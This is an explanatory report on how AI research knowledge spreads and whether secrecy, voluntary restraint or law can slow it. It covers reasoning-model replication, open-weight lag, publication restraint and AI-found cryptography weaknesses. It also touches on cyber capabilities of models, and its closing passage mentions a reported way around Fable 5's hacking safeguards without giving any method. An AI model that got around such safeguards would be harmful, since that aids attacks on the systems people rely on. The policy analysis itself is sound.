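Some insights make possible what no affordable amount of compute could achieve before. For those, k has no useful value, and the delay depends on how soon someone else has the same idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a correspondingly wide range, from weeks to years, for how long an insight stays valuable.

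### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of model capability have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

OpenAI kept the training method private and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. But it announced that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It also said that results improved with more of this training and when the model spent more time on each question. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what to try, but not how OpenAI had designed the rewards, which problems it had used, or what it had tried without success.

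DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and published both the weights and an account of the method. The central idea was simple. DeepSeek's researchers rewarded an ordinary language model according to fixed rules, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. A program checked whether the final answer was correct or the code ran, and whether the model had used the required format. The researchers supplied no human examples of reasoning.

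This first version reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed several languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the fix. The researchers started again with a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. They then had the model produce many answers, kept the best, added other material and trained on the resulting 800,000 or so samples. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful. Like the core idea of the transformer, this outline is short enough to pass on in a conversation.

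The four months between the releases of o1-preview and R1 are a poor measure of how long DeepSeek needed to copy o1. Some of DeepSeek's speed came from parallel discovery, because competitors had begun similar work before o1-preview's release in September 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more compute while they answer. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so it had the method to itself for longer than the release dates suggest. R1 was also the weaker model. On a combined score in which the best model of the period gets 100, Cloutier and colleagues put the original gap at about 12 points, and DeepSeek closed it only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

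*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that several other companies produced reasoning models within months of the first one's announcement, some with several times less training compute. It repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. It compares the pattern to the four-minute mile, which other runners put more effort into once one had shown it was possible.

It also describes an earlier case from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was far ahead of any other. A small academic team knew the general architecture but not the detailed design or the training methods. Within seven months the team had built a system that scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. The team published its paper in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published the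 details of AlphaFold 2.

In both cases, outsiders could see from the product what to aim for. Competitors may not know to look for hidden training tricks, so these cases are poor evidence of how long such tricks stay secret. The known examples also leave out secrets that outsiders have never noticed, so they probably make secrecy look less durable than it is.

### How far behind are the followers in 2026?

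Most estimates of the overall lag compare closed models with open-weight ones. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these estimates also roughly measure the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average, slightly more than in October 2025.

The lag looks longer on tests that developers cannot see in advance. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests it had selected beforehand, some of them private, and judged the model to be about eight months behind the frontier. The model seemed only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in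 the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate.

For security, hacking ability matters more than average ability across subjects. In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models four to seven months older. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months. UK AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the unusually large advances that Anthropic and OpenAI had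 made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, because Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and find that the time open-weight models took to match the first leading model halved with each period. In the latest period, a Chinese model overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. But another took six months to overtake OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, so the result depends partly on which leading model is chosen as the starting point. Three periods are also too few to establish a trend, and Epoch AI finds that the gap has widened slightly.

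All these figures measure the time between public releases. Leading companies use their models internally before releasing them, and OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, so the true lead can be months longer.

It is also unclear how much of the lag is due to secrecy. A follower that learned a new technique on the day of its release would still need to train a new model, which takes three months in Epoch AI's example. If that is typical, much of a four-to-eight-month lag would remain even if every laboratory published everything. Having less compute also lengthens followers' lag, though they can shorten it by training on the outputs of leading models. The lag therefore measures how long defenders have before others can match a frontier model, but not how long any single insight stayed secret.

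### Knowledge that takes practice

Some technologies spread slowly even after their inventors publish the details. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some laboratories failed even with such contact. The successful builders could not have written complete instructions, because they did not know which details mattered. For example, the length of one electrical lead was critical, but at first no one knew this.

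Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) made a similar argument about a much larger technology in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. American weapons designers told them that good judgement came from years of work beside experienced colleagues. They concluded that if design work stopped for long enough, the skill could die out with the people who had it, and a state would have to partly reinvent the weapons.

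Early bomb programmes fit this account. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test a copy until 1949. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American project, but took more than five years from deciding to build a bomb to its first test in 1952, compared with about three years for the American project. The delays can't be attributed to tacit knowledge alone, because both countries also had to build the industry that produces plutonium.

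*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) found that organisation mattered as much as expertise in biological weapons programmes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make effective weapons from anthrax or botulinum toxin. In the Soviet programme, secrecy kept apart teams that needed to learn from one another, which made it harder to turn laboratory results into production. Compartmentalisation at an AI company carries the same risk.

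AI research is easier to reproduce than any of these technologies in that code behaves much the same on any suitable computer, while bacteria differ from one batch to the next. An engineer who misunderstands a technique can often find the mistake in a small experiment within hours and try again, whereas a bomb designer gets few full tests. Many valuable insights are also compact. The main lesson of the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data fits in a sentence: developers should train smaller models on more data. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction cut the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four.

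Running the largest training jobs is closer to building a TEA laser. Engineers must keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, notice when a run is going wrong and decide whether they can save it. Few organisations get to practise this, and small experiments do not reveal every problem that appears at full scale. Followers' use of compute suggests that published methods are not enough. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI can read the literature and study the leaders' products, yet Epoch AI reports that they use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Some of those experiments must test new techniques, but others probably test which known ones work and how to combine them.

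Secrecy is therefore likely to delay competent rivals by months when an insight is compact and visible in a product, and perhaps by a year or more when it is hidden. Large-scale engineering skill can stay scarce for longer, mainly because acquiring it takes practice and expensive hardware. AI systems that do research are likely to shorten both delays. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, on one test of reproducing published research results, these systems went from about 20 per cent success in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

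## Will researchers hold back publication by choice?

A company's internal secrecy protects a result only until the company decides to publish it. Holding back publication requires no new law, but it works only if everyone who has the result holds back, including people elsewhere who found it independently.

### Who gains more from a published result?

Publication gives the same knowledge to people who would misuse it and people who would prevent the misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask which group gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the result anyway or lack the skill to apply it. Defenders gain a lot if publication draws more people to work on the problem, an effective defence exists, and they can install it widely at a reasonable cost.

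A simple formula combines the two sides. Let H be the harm attackers could do with a result, q the chance that they would soon get it without publication, and B the harm that better-informed defenders would prevent. Publication reduces total harm if:

B > (1 − q) × H

If attackers have a 90 per cent chance of getting a result anyway, publishing it adds only a tenth of the harm they could do with it, so even a modest benefit to defenders justifies publication. But that chance depends partly on what other researchers do. One person's silence achieves little if everyone else publishes freely, and a lot if everyone else holds back. Either openness or restraint can therefore sustain itself once it is the norm.

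In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first, then waits for a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing, so that the maker has time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that this practice suits AI research, because many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions. Nobody can stop the public being fooled by convincing fake text as quickly as a software company can fix a bug, which may take only weeks.

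*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review for AI companies by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, adds that a developer can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. This favours waiting when the risk is unclear. But waiting also delays the benefits of open publication, which lets other researchers, including some who work on safety, find errors, reproduce results and build on them.

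### The most optimistic researcher decides for everyone

Even well-meaning researchers may publish too much if each can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each researcher estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too favourable. Any one researcher can release the result, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member of the group.

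Suppose publication would do a net harm of one unit, and each researcher's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single researcher then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that publication would be beneficial. If five researchers judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. To bring that chance back to 16 per cent, each of the twenty would have to hold back unless they estimated a net benefit of at least 1.4 units.

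Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that researchers in this position should compare their evidence, allow for the likelihood that the person keenest to publish is mistaken, or defer to the group's judgement. Requiring unanimous consent creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member then decides and some useful research would be suppressed.

The model assumes that everyone wants the best outcome for the world. Real researchers also want credit, and companies want customers, so restraint is probably harder to sustain in practice than in the model. On the other hand, researchers who talk to one another don't make fully independent errors, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. Wasil and colleagues apply the curse to AI companies and conclude that indiscriminate sharing favours the least cautious developer, even if nine in ten are careful. They recommend that companies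 review the catastrophic risks of a paper before publishing it and store withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories, so that researchers can later prove they were first.

### Physicists and fission

In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that splitting uranium atoms might release enough neutrons to split more atoms in a chain reaction. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to keep their measurements of these neutrons private. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published its results in March and April. *Scientists with a Secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how the attempt then collapsed. Szilard and Enrico Fermi published their own measurements, and the French papers prompted German physicists to alert their government.

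A second attempt, in 1940, succeeded. War had begun in Europe, and most of the physicists still free to publish on fission worked in countries that feared a German bomb. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission before printing them. Authors agreed to delay publication, and the journals recorded when they received each paper. Louis Turner withheld a 1940 paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, an idea that pointed towards plutonium. The paper appeared in 1946 with its original date, as a time-stamped repository would allow today.

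The silence kept some useful details from Germany. Fermi had found that very pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them, and he agreed not to publish his measurement of its absorption. German physicists tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and chose heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this error delayed the German project, which also lacked money and political support.

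The halt in publication was also a clue that weapons work was under way. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had made about uranium. David Holloway (1994) recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Flerov found none, and noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He inferred that they were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet government restarted uranium research later that year, but it is unclear how much Flerov's letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb project.

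Flerov could draw a conclusion from the lack of papers because they stopped suddenly and on only one subject. Commercial secrecy in AI may hide more, because a company that never publishes its training methods does not reveal which of them it considers dangerous.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin separately made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people.

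In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only advise, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods and the exact mutations. Qualified scientists would get the missing details privately. But officials found no workable way to decide who qualified and to stop those people from passing the details on. Fouchier had also already presented his findings at a conference that September.

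Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because health workers could look for the same mutations in wild viruses. In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, supporting Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by June, so the dispute delayed publication by only about half a year.

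Flu researchers had more success with a pause on the experiments themselves. In January 2012, 39 of them announced that they would stop these experiments for 60 days, and they later extended the pause until January 2013. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and all of them risked losing funding and public trust if they ignored the concern. The pause also prevented new results, so no one had to decide who should see them.

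### GPT-2 and its copies

The best-known early case in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a paper on the method but released only a small version of the model, because it worried people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. This approach, called staged release, is meant to let developers and outsiders look for misuse at each step.

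Other people could build the full version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had withheld. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had made his own version and planned to release it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version. *OpenAI Said Its Code Was Risky. Two Grads Re-Created It Anyway* (Simonite, 2019) put the computing cost at about $50,000. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that withholding the model protected nobody, since almost anyone could repeat their work. Once they had released their version, Leahy's restraint made no difference, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

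OpenAI's review, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found no strong evidence of misuse by the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. The fear may have been exaggerated, or misuse may have been hard to see. The delay gave researchers several months to study how to detect machine-written text. But the delay lasted only because few people had yet bothered to copy the model, which a small team could do from the published paper.

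AI companies are using staged release again, now for much stronger models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, to selected partners before the public. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI later released GPT 5.6 to a small group of partners first, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the federal government had asked for this. Copying such a model costs far more than copying GPT-2 did, so a staged release should now give defenders more time, but that time is limited because open-weight models are only months behind in hacking ability.

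### What frontier developers leave out

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the mixture of training data and many of the training settings. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, design, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Either reason would have been enough, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

Other developers moved in the same direction. Wasil and colleagues note that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested in the same period that the industry might have to stop publishing its research openly. Leading companies now publish long documents with their models, but these mostly cover test results, known risks and safeguards. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led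 by researchers at Stanford, scored companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed the criteria. Companies disclosed particularly little about training data and compute.

Google DeepMind began holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before publication, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*. Researchers also had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper under the new rules. DeepMind said the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

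A six-month delay matters in AI, where a technique that halves training costs may keep its advantage for about that long. The rule is also easy to enforce, because the employer controls when its staff submit papers. But the company reportedly adopted the rule to protect its competitive position, so it doesn't necessarily cover the most dangerous work. A company that withholds results for profit will also publish them when publishing becomes more profitable, and Wasil and colleagues point out that publications and model releases attract investors and talented researchers.

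### Open-weight releases as a source of know-how

Developers of open-weight models reveal far more, because anyone who downloads a model can see how many layers it has, how they fit together and how the model divides text into units. They can also run experiments on it and train it further. The weights do not reveal the training data, the settings used during training or the experiments that failed, so developers can still withhold this information. When OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, it said little about their training data and methods.

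Some Chinese developers publish their methods too. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model explained how the company reduced the memory the model needs and saved compute by training with less precise numbers. It also gave the number of chip-hours the final run took. In February 2025 DeepSeek released code that it used to run models efficiently across many chips, which is also the kind of engineering knowledge that otherwise spreads slowly.

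Competitors used what DeepSeek published. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's and a new method for keeping very large training runs stable. Zhipu AI's GLM-5, released in February 2026, uses a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. Each company therefore starts from the others' latest results, and so does anyone else who reads the reports. DeepSeek continued to publish in 2026, with a technical paper on its V4 model.

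These companies have reasons to keep publishing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that closed methods give only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earns respect and helps attract talent. A developer behind the leaders loses less by publishing, since the leaders may already know its techniques. It also gains users who would otherwise choose a stronger closed model.

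American companies that keep quiet protect only the techniques that nobody else has found. Competitors that are now behind might also become more secretive if they took the lead, because they would then have more to lose.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

The clearest recent case of restraint concerns knowledge that AI produced, not a method for building AI. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

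The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to prevent their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Without these safeguards, a customer with a good enough model might rediscover what the companies chose not to publish.

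They described no immediate threat to the public. Their remedy is post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to these methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

The secret lasted for months, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Google, to a lesser extent, had also reported faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

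OpenAI also restricted the work internally. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reported that any such work was to stay "need-to-know". OpenAI declined to comment.

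Anthropic did publish another discovery, also made with AI, on 30 November. It was a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography. The attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer, so publishing it gave attackers almost nothing, while other cryptographers could check it and learn from it. The two decisions are consistent under Shevlane and Dafoe's test.

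The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects US government communications, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and then confine it to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this account to the *New York Times*, which relied on unnamed sources. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

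On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed the accounts of a requested pause. The companies mentioned neither a request nor a pause in their joint statement. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in making that argument. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that modern cryptography earned trust through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest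 in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Her objection is strong because two companies made such discoveries separately within months. If both had paused, a third team could still have gone ahead, and defenders would have learned later which systems to replace. The main argument for a pause is the risk of theft, since a discovery that nobody has made cannot be stolen and no AI company can be confident of keeping out a determined state. A small, closely guarded team would be a compromise, though it would leave the NSA with early access to weaknesses it might want to exploit.

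On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, and mentioned discoveries by AI companies without naming the affected methods. The same day, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the wording with the agency's earlier advice and concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The companies have not confirmed this, but anyone looking for the weakness now had a good idea of where to start, much as Flerov had in 1942.

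The technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre soon said that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*), which removed any doubt that there was something to find. The government could hardly have avoided revealing this much, because operators of computer systems won't rush an expensive change without a reason.

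Partial disclosure also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which cryptocurrencies fell sharply and even security experts struggled to judge the threat. Independent experts could have helped, but Soghoian's understanding in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) was that those who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

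The companies need the method to stay secret until about mid-2027, roughly a year after the talks with the government began. If finding the weaknesses depends mainly on a model's ability, the lag of open-weight models suggests that outsiders could have the means within about a year, close to the companies' deadline. This is a rough guess, since the search may also need unusual skill or a lot of compute. Most other organisations will take longer to change their systems. Withholding the method also can't fully protect messages that adversaries have already recorded and plan to decrypt later.

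### When restraint lasts

Restraint has worked best when only a few people held the knowledge, all of them feared the same outcome, and they knew when they could stop holding back. The physicists of 1940 expected to publish after the war. The flu researchers first agreed to pause their work for only 60 days. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the cryptography they found weaknesses in, so a leak of those weaknesses would hurt them both, and they can stop holding back once people have replaced it.

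These conditions seldom apply to a new way of training AI. Many developers don't share the fear because they see wider access to AI as a benefit, and some profit from spreading it. There is also no later fix that makes publication safe, as repairing a program or replacing a cipher does. A developer that holds back for safety reasons may have to do so indefinitely, while a rival that finds the same technique can publish it and take the credit.

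An agreed delay could supply the missing end date. If the leading developers all waited six months before publishing methods that make models much more capable, each would lose little, because their researchers would still get credit and the field would still get the results. The delay would matter most for techniques only those developers had found. It would become less effective as soon as a capable developer outside the agreement published something equivalent, and open-weight companies in China already have the ability and incentive to do so.

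## Can governments forbid or license the spread of AI knowledge?

A law can bind developers who would never hold back voluntarily, at least in the country that passes it. A government can classify knowledge as secret, require a licence to share it with foreigners, or forbid the research that would produce it.

### Secret from the moment of discovery

The US government ordinarily classifies only information that it owns, produces or controls, which excludes a private company's training methods. Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of the nuclear material in them. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the Act makes it secret as soon as it exists, whoever thought of it. That would include a bomb design a physicist worked out at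 home from published papers. Congress loosened the Act in 1954 so that private companies could receive some of the data and build a civilian nuclear industry.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal limits on AI regulation, calls the Atomic Energy Act a "ready precedent" for classifying AI research. It suggests that nuclear secrecy has worked, since no terrorist group is publicly known to have a nuclear weapon. But a terrorist group with a perfect design would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can make, so the absence of a known terrorist weapon doesn't show how much secrecy contributed.

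An AI version of the Act would also be harder to draft. Bomb designs have few other uses, so Congress could describe the secret category in a few lines. If an AI law covered every general-purpose training method, thousands of researchers could create state secrets in their ordinary work without realising it.

The government can also keep a private invention secret when the inventor applies for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency believes publication might harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor not to disclose the invention. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who knowingly breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years, but one who obeys can claim compensation.

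Officials have issued hundreds of secrecy orders for cryptography. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

Secrecy orders have a low legal threshold, and an office already exists to administer them. But they cover only people who seek a patent, which eventually requires publishing the method. An AI company that wants to keep a training technique secret has no reason to apply for one, and a researcher who wants to give the technique away can post it online without applying.

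The courts have tested the born-secret rule against a publisher only once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the article contained Restricted Data. A federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish it.

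The order held for about six months. That September a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter from an amateur researcher who had pieced together much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Readers could also infer from the lawsuit that Morland had got something right, since the government would have had little reason to suppress a mistaken design.

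### What the First Amendment would allow

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher use those words as the test a ban on publishing AI research would have to pass.

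Mark and Scher concluded in 2025 that classifying AI research would lead to a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. The government could overcome that presumption only with hard evidence of the danger. In the *Progressive* case, it could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher wrote that there was no comparable evidence for AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

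The attacks on cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in 2026 would probably come closer to passing the test than any training method. An attacker could use them against systems now in service, and nobody can make a message private again once a stranger has read it. A technique that halves the cost of training does harm only if someone uses it to build a model and someone then misuses that model, and a judge could doubt either step.

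Computer code both expresses ideas and makes machines do things, so courts have had to decide whether it counts as speech. In the 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a weapon, and told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Bernstein sued. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the appeals court agreed that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling, so *Bernstein* binds no other court.

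Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in AI development but not model weights. People write algorithms in readable code, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. Weights are more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because people don't exchange ideas by reading trillions of numbers. The *Bernstein* panel did not extend its ruling to object code. The Supreme Court has not settled either point, and a judge might give a company's algorithms less protection than an academic's.

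If this is right, the law helps developers least with the compact ideas they most need to protect, since those leak most easily and would be hardest for the government to suppress.

A rule requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would have a better chance in court. Mark and Scher argue that such a rule would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and that the government would have to justify each refusal. Courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does rather than what it expresses, including restrictions on code for making untraceable guns. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid even peaceful training for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. But Mark and Scher doubt that classifying research would survive in court,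 and their doubts carry more weight than an opponent's would because they favour restriction and call such classification "sound" policy.

The government can avoid much of this litigation by getting researchers' consent. It can classify work that it pays for, and in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced a former intelligence officer's promise to submit his writing for review. A national AI project could bind its staff in the same way, but their agreements would not bind an outsider who independently discovered one of the project's techniques.

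Prosecuting people after they publish is legally easier than stopping them, but by then the knowledge is already public. Mark and Scher add that officials often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence can reveal more secrets. The threat of prison may still deter employees who would otherwise leak.

### Exports that never leave the country

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations define "technology" as the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Emailing a controlled design file abroad is an export, and so is explaining the design to someone abroad over the phone.

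The regulations also cover conversations inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or people with refugee status. A company must therefore know the nationality and immigration status of everyone who can open a controlled file or sit in on a technical meeting.

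Two exclusions keep most AI science outside these rules. The first covers published information, which is anything the public can get and freely pass on, such as material from journals, open conferences and websites. It also covers manuscripts submitted to journals for publication. The second covers fundamental research, which is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely and have not agreed to keep secret. A professor can therefore discuss an unpublished experiment with a foreign student, provided they intend to publish the results.

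The second exclusion reflects a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985, after officials worried about Soviet access to American laboratories. Under the directive, fundamental research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify any research it needed to control. The exclusions also help export law avoid the First Amendment problem in *Bernstein*, since requiring a licence to publish would be a prior restraint.

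A frontier developer's unpublished training recipe does not qualify for either exclusion. The Commerce Department could add such recipes to its control list, and the company would then need licences for many transfers to foreign partners and staff. But the company could usually end the control by publishing the recipe, so export licensing does little to stop companies that want to share, though it reinforces secrecy at companies that already want it.

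Encryption shows how much controlled technology can spread through lawful publication. While the United States still controlled exports of encryption software, the makers of PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed its source code in books, which people could lawfully take abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

A January 2025 Commerce Department rule extended controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

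### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the government used export law again, this time to control access to particular models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that officials were concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. It describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

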